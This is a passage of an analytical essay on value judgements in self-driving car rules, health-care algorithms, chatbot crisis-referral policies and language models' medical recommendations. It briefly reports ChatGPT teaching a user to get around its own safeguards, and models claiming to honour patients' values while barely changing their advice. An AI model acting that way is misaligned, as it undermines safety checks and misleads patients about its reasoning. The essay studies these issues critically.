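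Investigators can reconstruct such a sequence of choices in great detail, but they start with a crash, so they don't look for cases where action suppression stopped a test car from braking for a plastic bag and prevented a rear-end collision. The NTSB's report is therefore strong evidence that Uber's rules contributed to Herzberg's death and that safer options were available, but it can't show how many injuries the same rules prevented. Estimating that would require counting how often the system suppressed braking and how often the hazard was real, and working out what would have happened without suppression.

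### Waymo's cars on closed freeways

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. Waymo said the encounters in construction zones had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway trips in other states but continued to operate on ordinary streets.

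The public statements don't establish whether the cars failed to detect the closure or detected it and acted wrongly. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can both detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which covers both possibilities. Waymo filed a recall on 19 November, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports only that the cars may enter a closed lane and keep driving in "unusual circumstances", and that the company is still working on a remedy.

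The video of the patrol cars is just as inconclusive. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes the Waymo edging towards an opening and hesitating before an officer blocked it. The software may have registered the patrol cars as obstacles without recognising that they were closing the road, or it may have recognised the closure and given it too little weight.

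Waymo was a little more specific about similar incidents earlier in the year, in its filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In April, six cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" signs for closed ramps and drove past them, which is a failure of detection. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize" the construction zone, which leaves open whether the fault was in the cars' priorities, their detection, or both. The software update in June improved recognition and gave construction zones a higher priority, so even if the update had fully worked, it would not have shown which change was necessary.

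The update did not end the problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the November filing lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

Other filings by Waymo describe clear failures of the decision rule. In April 2026, an empty car detected flood water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down is a reasonable compromise if the water may be a shallow puddle, but the car should stop once deep water is likely enough. Waymo's rule for faster roads did not always make it stop.

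In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The software gave priority to getting out of the way of certain vehicles, including buses. If it classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, the car could drive on, even though children might be crossing. The priority had been in the software for some time, but it began causing this behaviour only in 2025, after Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Separating estimates from decision rules makes each easier to revise, as Jeffrey's argument suggests, but a new estimator can change what an old rule does. Waymo's fix gave higher priority to staying stopped for the bus. NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix worked, because most of the known violations happened after it.

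A crash in May 2026 resembles Uber's problem with discarded positions. A Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. According to AutoSpies, passing traffic then hid the officer from view, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. The signal still applied, but the car no longer acted on it once the officer was out of sight.

### Injury averages and individual rules

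Waymo says that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. These are strong reasons to want such cars on the road. The figures also reflect the injuries that the cars avoid, which crash investigations miss.

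But an average combines the effects of all the car's rules. Suppose that human drivers would cause 100 crashes with injuries over some distance and Waymo's cars cause 18. If engineers could have prevented one of the 18 with a better rule for closed lanes, that fix would have raised the reduction only from 82% to 83%. A more useful way to judge a rule is to compare the car with that rule to the same car with a better one. Beating the average human driver is also an easier test than matching a careful and competent one, the legal standard discussed below.

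The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Passengers get much of the benefit of a safer taxi, while a car that enters a closed lane mainly endangers the people working there. Nobody has been hurt in these incidents so far, which may be partly luck, so they have added nothing to the injury figures. Even if the eleven incidents in the November filing were independent, the absence of a collision would be statistically compatible with a collision risk of up to about 24% each time a car enters a closed lane.

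The DMV's restriction may also cause harm. Some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will travel with a human driver instead, and more of them will be injured if the 82% figure holds on freeways. It may not, because it covers all of Waymo's driverless driving and the company began offering freeway trips only in 2025. The DMV closed freeways to Waymo but left ordinary streets open, accepting some additional risk to passengers to protect road workers from a fault that had returned after one attempt to fix it.

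## Audits of health-care algorithms and records of chatbot crisis rules

People discovered the faults in the automated cars because the cars hit someone or drove into a closed lane. A program that leaves a sick patient off a list causes no such event, and the patient may never learn that the list exists. To find a value judgement in such a system, someone has to compare its scores with what happened to the people it scored, or obtain its rules.

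### Predicted cost as a measure of need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as more attention from nurses and quicker appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited one widely used product. According to slides about the audit from SCAN Health Plan, an American insurer, hospitals use this product on 70 million patients a year.

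At the hospital in the audit, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. The software did not use race as an input. The researchers had every patient's score, medical records and costs, so they could compare Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. But at the cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

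The software accurately predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which was its actual task. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the gap in illness disappeared. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

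Predicting cost made some sense, because sick people usually cost more, hospitals already have the bills, and these programmes are partly meant to avoid expensive emergencies. A hospital that only wanted to save money might still prefer to predict cost. The audit doesn't settle which purpose a hospital should adopt, but it shows that hospitals wanting to help the sickest patients were using a score built for a different purpose.

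Counting chronic conditions involves judgements too. A simple count gives a mild condition as much weight as a severe one. It also includes only diagnosed conditions, so even the new model could understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues write in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that the developers were explicitly worried about bias but failed to see that their choice of outcome concealed it. Exposing the problem therefore took someone with data on both cost and health, because asking the developers about their intentions would not have revealed it.

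After the audit, Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer, which found the same pattern in a national sample of about 3.7 million patients. In a test, predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%, but this doesn't show how many hospitals switched to a corrected version. New York regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company in October 2019 to demand an explanation. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals that receive federal money to look for decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar factors as inputs, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The cost algorithm did not use race as an input, so a hospital that checked only for race would have missed the problem.

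### Why low predicted risk can be a bad reason to send a patient home

A score that predicts health instead of cost can still be unsafe to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One model assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma.

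The pattern was real. Patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients. Some invented numbers show how a hospital could go wrong by acting on this:

1. Suppose that patients with asthma have a 20% risk of dying if they stay at home and a 5% risk in intensive care. Other patients have an 8% risk at home and a 7% risk in hospital.
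2. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so they send nearly all the patients with asthma to intensive care. The records show that 5% of them die, compared with 7% or 8% of the others.
3. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, provided that doctors go on treating them in the same way.
4. The hospital starts sending patients with the lowest predicted risk home. This removes the treatment that made the prediction true, and the risk for patients with asthma rises from 5% to 20%.

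The hospital needs to know how much admission would reduce each patient's risk. In this example, admission reduces the risk by 15 percentage points for a patient with asthma and by one point for anyone else, so patients with asthma should be admitted first. The collision-avoidance prototype described earlier makes this kind of comparison to determine whether to alert.

More records of the same kind would make the estimate of the 5% more precise, but they wouldn't solve the problem, because they would include hardly any patients with asthma who stayed at home. Testing the model on held-out records wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the patients in those records received the same treatment. A trial that sent patients with asthma home at random would produce the missing data, but it would be unethical.

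The researchers noticed the pattern only because one of their models consisted of rules that a doctor could read. Their most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could inspect in this way. It had probably learned the same pattern, and it might have learned others that no doctor would think to look for, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients. Deleting asthma from its inputs would not have reliably fixed the problem, because a network can partly infer asthma from other inputs, such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that shows the effect of each input as a graph, which doctors can correct by hand.

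The mistake in this case is mainly about cause and effect. It is a reasonable value judgement that patients at the lowest risk of death can do without a hospital bed, if "risk" means their risk at home. An auditor who discussed only values could approve the rule without noticing the danger.

### What ChatGPT's detections trigger

People also tell chatbots that they want to kill themselves or someone else. The company then has to decide whether to show a message, have an employee read the conversation, or tell a third party. OpenAI set out its rules for ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It trained the model to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to harm others went to a small team of reviewers, who could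 ban the account. If they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not report self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes in more detail how the company handles conversations that may involve violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. The staff can dismiss the case, ban the user, or refer the case for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Since autumn 2025, it may also notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

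In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative for it to notify about a serious self-harm concern (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Since July, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). In October, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence.

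| What OpenAI detects | Response to the user | Who else may learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's suicidal intent | Crisis line and encouragement to seek help | A trusted contact, if the adult has named one |
| Signs of acute distress in a teenager | Crisis line and encouragement to seek help | Linked parents |
| An adult's plan to harm others | Ban | Police, if the risk is imminent and credible |
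| A teenager's plan to harm others | Ban | Linked parents, and police on the same condition |
| Fixation on violence | End of the chat, and a pause of the account if this recurs | Nobody yet; OpenAI is working on alerts to parents about pauses |

Human reviewers check a case before OpenAI notifies a trusted contact, tells a parent about a child's distress, or contacts the police. The crisis message and the ending of a chat are automatic. This keeps the threshold low for responses that do little damage if they are mistaken. Showing a hotline number to a user who doesn't need it causes brief irritation, while a mistaken police visit may frighten a family or lead to violence.

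Anthropic has some similar rules for its chatbot, Claude. In December 2025 it described a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with crisis resources. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that the company reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, one over an alleged threat against its chief executive. He points out that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports.

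### Why suicidal users and threatening users get different treatment

Suicide and murder each end a life, so counting deaths can't explain why OpenAI tells the police only about threats to others. OpenAI cites privacy, but a police report also invades the privacy of someone who threatens others. The privacy argument needs another premise, such as that people may take risks with their own lives that they may not impose on others. This moral view is familiar, but some people reject it, especially when mental illness has impaired the person's judgement.

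There are also practical reasons for the difference. A suicidal person who expects the police to be called may stop confiding in the chatbot and so never see the hotline number. Officers may handle a mental health crisis badly. These are predictions about what people will do, and evidence could prove them wrong.

The trusted contact feature gives an adult much more control than the process for violence. The user chooses the contact in advance and can remove them at any time. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and OpenAI says the message contains no transcript. The company aims to finish the human review in under an hour. Relying on consent protects privacy, but someone who has no close friend, or who never opens the settings, gets only the hotline and the chatbot's encouragement to seek help.

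OpenAI's refusal to report self-harm also applies only to reports it would make on its own initiative. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) may disclose user data if it believes in good faith that a person is in danger of death or serious injury. That could include a suicidal user if the police requested the data.

### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. 444.hu's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report on that decision. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged them. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages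 might point to real violence and urged managers to alert the Canadian authorities, but the managers decided against it.

OpenAI's explanation was that the account showed no "credible and imminent planning". It said it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause. MobileSyrup (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned "over-enforcement" could upset young people.

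The attack came eight months after the ban, so the employees could have been right that no threat was imminent. Requiring an imminent threat before reporting makes sense if someone can keep watching and report later. But a ban ends the conversation OpenAI was watching, so OpenAI gets no further evidence unless the person returns. Van Rootselaar did return with a second account, but OpenAI discovered it only after the police had released her name.

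Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria more flexible, so that a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, the means and the timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems.

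O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, so at least part of it preceded the shooting. Changing a rule doesn't affect old cases unless someone reviews them, as with defibrillators that doctors programmed before MADIT-RIT. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The lawsuit also alleges that one phone call could have prevented the deaths. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI called the shooting an "unspeakable tragedy" and said it remains committed to working with the authorities. It has sought dismissal of related lawsuits by victims and families,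 arguing that they belong in a Canadian court.

According to 444.hu, the police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A call about the messages might have persuaded them to do more, or added little to what they already knew.

### Privacy, false reports and missed deaths

The first critics thought OpenAI reported too much. After the August 2025 statement, Al-Sibai described in Futurism how angry users were to learn that the company scans conversations and may pass them to the police. In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, heise online asked OpenAI whether it scans every conversation and raised the question of which country's police it would tell.

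After Tumbler Ridge, most of the pressure on OpenAI was to report more threats. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Canada's AI minister said he had seen no detailed plan for carrying out OpenAI's promises. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about threats that the company failed to pass on, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026).

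An invented example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 flagged accounts, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company reports 100 accounts to the police, including five of the ten. Under a looser rule, it reports 1,000, including eight. The looser rule finds three more attackers but also sends the police to 897 more people who would have hurt nobody. A company that chooses the looser rule treats a missed attacker as at least 299 times as bad as a needless report.

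Many people would accept that ratio if the police prevented every attack they heard about and a needless report led only to a short, polite visit. If the police could stop only one attack in ten, there would be about 3,000 needless reports for each attack prevented. The acceptable ratio also depends on the country, since a report may lead to a conversation with a social worker in one place and to months in custody in another.

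Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a farmer in Brazil whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Investigators accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether he was leading the conversation or responding to suggestions.

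OpenAI cites this case to support its claim that referrals are disrupting violent plots. The claim may be true, but the absence of an attack doesn't prove it, because the man may never have intended one, or the arrest may have stopped him. The pneumonia records have the same weakness. If most of the people OpenAI reports never attack anyone, the reports may have been unnecessary or may have prevented attacks.

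The company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that it did not say how many led to arrests, how the total compares with earlier quarters, or how many conversations it reviewed. At Britain's Southport Inquiry, set up after the murder of three girls in 2024, an OpenAI executive testified that experts in its legal team make the judgement calls (reported in HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*). This testimony identifies who applies the rule, but not how many needless reports they would accept to catch one more attacker.

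### Testing the rules from outside

Testing can show whether a product behaves as its company's written policy intends. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit organisation Common Sense Media, posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

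Three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts in one part of the test called for a crisis response. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the older version gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases and the teenage version in 23%. References to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. The psychiatrists' threshold for a crisis is itself a judgement, and OpenAI disputes that the tests reflect expert opinion. But both versions received the same 201 prompts, so a strict panel can't by itself explain the fall.

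The testers also spent up to an hour discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for much older accounts with weeks of such conversations, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. OpenAI replied that alerts may take a few hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have finished before then (the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026)). It also mentioned a possible technical fault.

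If OpenAI is right, the test shows little about how often alerts fail on established accounts, but it does show a gap of several hours in which a parent who has just linked an account, perhaps out of worry, may wrongly believe that alerts are working. OpenAI's records of flags and reviews, which the testers didn't have, could show whether the system missed the conversations, a reviewer dismissed them or the alerts were not yet active. The institute gets some of its money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it evaluates, which makes its independence harder to judge, although here its conclusion went against a funder.

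British Columbia has had even less information, because OpenAI refused its request for Van Rootselaar's chat records. The province is therefore disputing a decision without having seen the evidence behind it. Days after the lawsuit, an American journalist revealed some of the conversations. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, writes that they showed the chatbot teaching Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards, and that the journalist was still waiting for answers from the company. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to guard users' conversations, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from checking whether its staff applied the threshold sensibly.

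An auditor could examine the threshold without publishing anyone's messages. Independent experts could be given confidential access to a random sample of flagged conversations, including ones that reviewers dismissed, then make their own decisions and compare them with OpenAI's. Obermeyer and colleagues had this kind of access, since they could see the patients the software passed over as well as those it selected. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of chats it ends automatically.

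## Measurements of values in language models' medical recommendations

OpenAI has written down what should happen when ChatGPT detects a crisis, but no such document covers most of the medical advice that chatbots give. Developers train a language model on text and then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers, without entering a number for how bad a missed cancer or an unwanted operation is. Researchers can find out whether the model's recommendations favour some values over others only by giving it cases and recording what it recommends. Here, a model's "values" means a pattern in its recommendations, whether or not the model cares about anything.

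### The same boy seen by a doctor and an insurer

An early demonstration, in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), uses the case of a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about 90% of boys his age, for no known reason. His growth hormone level peaks at 8 in a test. American doctors count anything above 10 as normal, while doctors in many other countries count anything above 7, so experts disagree about whether he has a deficiency. Even if they agreed on that, they could disagree about treatment, which means two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, for little or no extra height. The boy might think even two centimetres are worth the treatment when his insurer does not.

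Yu and colleagues gave this case to OpenAI's GPT-4 three times, in the role of the treating physician, the insurance company or the parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended the hormone in the role of a specialist and gave a scientific rationale for refusing it in the role of an insurer. The medical facts were the same each time, so the role must have made the difference. A company that builds a product on such a model can write the role into instructions that patients never see.

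The example doesn't show how strongly the model favours either side when nobody assigns it a role, because an actor asked to play an insurer would argue for refusal too. But the model's default behaviour also reflects people's judgements. According to Yu and colleagues, OpenAI adjusted InstructGPT, an earlier model, using only about 40 contractors, who wrote and ranked example answers.

Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, looked for defaults by asking models to choose between patients. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) uses these choices as a simple way to probe a model's values without an overall theory of its preferences. Kohane decided which patient should come first in each of 200 simulated pairs, then compared his decisions with those of three models. The models agreed with him on easy pairs, but much less often when both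 patients had acute needs. GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself. When Kohane showed the models a sample of his decisions, GPT-4's choices moved closer to his and those of Anthropic's Claude moved further away.

A model's disagreement with one doctor, Kohane, doesn't show that its priorities are unusual, since another doctor might also have disagreed with him. Comparing a model's priorities with doctors' requires a panel of physicians and a way to infer priorities from choices.

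### How ValuePrism infers priorities from choices

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built a test called ValuePrism around four principles from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly, including in how a hospital shares its resources). In medical ethics, these principles are deliberately unranked.

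The test consists of 50 dilemmas. Each describes a patient and two medically reasonable options, and either choice sacrifices something. In one, a physician must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. Every option is tagged as promoting, violating or being neutral toward each ethical principle. Holding the patient is tagged as promoting beneficence and nonmaleficence and violating autonomy and justice. Neither the models nor the physicians who take the test see the tags.

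OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 of them to check that each was clinically plausible and involved a real conflict between values, and they rejected 60. They edited about half of the 50 that remained and changed the tags in 36%.

To infer priorities, Chandak and colleagues count "promotes" as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "violates" as −1, and subtract the second option's tags from the first option's. The result is a difference $\Delta$ for each principle. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, their logistic model is

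$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_A\Delta_A + w_B\Delta_B + w_N\Delta_N + w_J\Delta_J ,$$

where $w_A$, $w_B$, $w_N$ and $w_J$ are the weights on autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice.

Suppose the first option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, while the second is neutral on autonomy and promotes beneficence. The difference is 1 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. Someone with weights of 1.2 on autonomy and 0.4 on beneficence gets a total of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance of choosing the first option. If the weight on beneficence were 0.8, the total would be −0.4 and the chance 40%. The researchers work backwards from someone's choices across all 50 cases to find the four weights that best reproduce them.

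The weights are then converted into shares that add up to 100%. A setting in the conversion controls how large the differences between shares are. It was chosen by checking how well the method recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision makers. A 44% share for autonomy therefore doesn't mean that autonomy was the deciding value in 44% of the cases.

Unlike the methods described earlier for inferring a cost ratio, ValuePrism doesn't collect probabilities. If two physicians disagree about the psychiatric patient because one thinks suicide is more likely, the method records their disagreement as a difference in values. Giving everyone the same written case reduces this problem, but people can still make different predictions from it.

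### Consistent models and divided physicians

Chandak and colleagues gave each of 12 models every case ten times, using a setting that allows the answers to vary. Twenty-five American physicians answered each case once. The researchers measured variation by entropy, which is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they split evenly.

Eleven of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, meaning each gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. A patient who gets the same answer twice from a model therefore cannot tell from this whether doctors would agree.

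Neither the wording of the cases nor the instruction to choose explains this consistency. When the researchers reworded the sentences about values without changing their meaning, three leading models changed fewer than 9% of their decisions, compared with 3% when they were given the original text again. Without the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one of the options in about 99% of their answers.

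However, the models' entropy figure shows how often one model gives the same answer, while the physicians' figure shows how often 25 physicians agree with each other. Each physician answered only once, so the study can't show whether individual physicians are less consistent than models.

Eight of the 12 models had inferred priorities within the range around the physicians' pooled priorities that contained 95% of individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% in the physicians' pooled priorities. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, helped to fund the study.

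Falling within the physicians' range is a lenient standard. The method estimates each physician's four weights from only 50 answers, so statistical noise adds to the spread between physicians and widens the range. A different analysis, which pools information across physicians, flagged the same four models and several more.

### One model for many patients

The 12 models differed from each other about as much as the physicians did, but a patient usually consults only one model. Suppose 60% of physicians would recommend surgery for a certain kind of patient and 40% would recommend waiting. If 10,000 such patients each see a different physician, about 4,000 are advised to wait, but if they all ask one model that always recommends surgery, none are. Asking that model again doesn't change the recommendation, whereas a patient who sees another physician has a real chance of hearing a different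 view.

This can be a problem even if the model always sides with the majority of physicians, because the minority's recommendation may suit some patients better, such as those who fear surgery more than a slow decline. A widely used model that slightly favours intervention could also shift health spending in many places at once. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in American health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did.

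Consistency is not a fault in itself, because a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty. A model that recommended surgery to a random 60% of patients would match the physicians' split without helping anyone. Chandak and colleagues suggest showing the answers of several models with different priorities, but they point out that choosing the models and deciding how to count their votes would also require value judgements.

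### Disagreement about the value tags

The inferred priorities depend on the accuracy of the tags. If discharging a patient is tagged as promoting autonomy, every discharge raises the estimated weight on autonomy. To test the tags, Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians tag the cases again without seeing the original tags. Two physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.527, which is moderate at best. Most disagreements (83%) were about whether an option affected a principle at all, rather than whether it promoted or violated it.

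The researchers then recalculated the priorities from the same decisions, using the new tags. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed little. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro the furthest away. But only six of the 12 models kept the same top priority, and only two kept the same order of all four priorities. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-5.2 recommends differently from these physicians, but weak evidence for specific rankings, such as a claim that a model puts justice second.

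The panel's members were volunteers, mostly from American academic hospitals, and physicians elsewhere may weigh autonomy differently. The cases exclude much of what good doctors do in a dilemma, such as consulting a colleague or negotiating a compromise with the family.

A later study with a similar tagging scheme found much less variety between models. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 dilemmas about rare diseases, and every model put justice first. Justice can mean sharing resources equally, giving priority to the sickest patient, or getting the most benefit from a budget, and the models mostly favoured equal shares. Equal shares could be bad for someone with a rare disease who urgently needs an expensive treatment.

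The models' choices depended heavily on who was making the decision. They favoured justice when a committee decided, but moved towards beneficence when a medical team did and towards autonomy when the patient did. Committees decided in about 60% of the cases that named a decision maker, so a different mix of cases might have changed which value the models favoured most overall. The effect resembles what happened with GPT-4 and the insurer, but it is subtler because the decision maker here was just a detail of the case. The study tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Although it came out later than ValuePrism, some of its models were older than ValuePrism's, which may explain some of the difference.

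### Acknowledging a preference and acting on it

A model's default priorities would matter less if it adjusted them to what each patient wants. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested for this adjustment by adding a statement from the patient to a medical case, for example that quality of life matters more than length of life. There were 12 statements, two opposing ones on each of six topics, and a control version of the case with no stated preference. Four models made a recommendation for each version and rated its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5.

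The sensitivity index is the change in this rating from the control version, divided by four, the largest change the scale allows. A move from 3 to 2 gives an index of 0.25.

| Model | Default aggressiveness | Average sensitivity index | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
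| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 63% |

Every response from the four models included a statement that the patient's values had been taken into account, but the ratings changed by only about half a point to one point on average. Basu also gives the change as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the index implies 13% to 27%.

A model can take a patient's values into account and still have a low index. A model that starts at 2 can go down by only one point, so its index can't exceed 0.25 for a patient who wants less treatment. Some statements also give little reason to change the treatment. A patient who wants to make the final decision, for example, isn't asking for a more or less aggressive recommendation, and statements about autonomy had the smallest effect, 0.09. It is more worrying that three of the models failed to move in the direction the patient's statement implied in a quarter or more of the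 relevant cases.

Basu rewrote the instructions for GPT-5.2 in six ways. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the index. Asking it to score each treatment against those values, or to disclose its own default leaning, improved the direction in one of eight conditions. None of the improvements was statistically significant.

This pilot study used two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort, and ran each version once. The models rated their own recommendations, and no clinician checked whether a recommendation rated "2" involved less treatment than one rated "3". The results justify a larger study but can't support a ranking of the four models.

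### Choosing who gets a kidney

When two patients need the same organ, their wishes can't determine who should get it, since both want it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same choices earlier researchers had given to members of the public. In one set, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents.

When patients differed only in age or drinking, most models chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. Most models departed from the majority's preference for patients with more dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer. This difference is not obviously a mistake, because many people would object to a rule that gives childless patients the lowest priority.

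Another set showed how the models combined several attributes. The models and 289 human respondents chose between every pair of eight types of patient, who were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The human respondents generally put age before drinking, but would still pass over a young patient who drank heavily and was in remission. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

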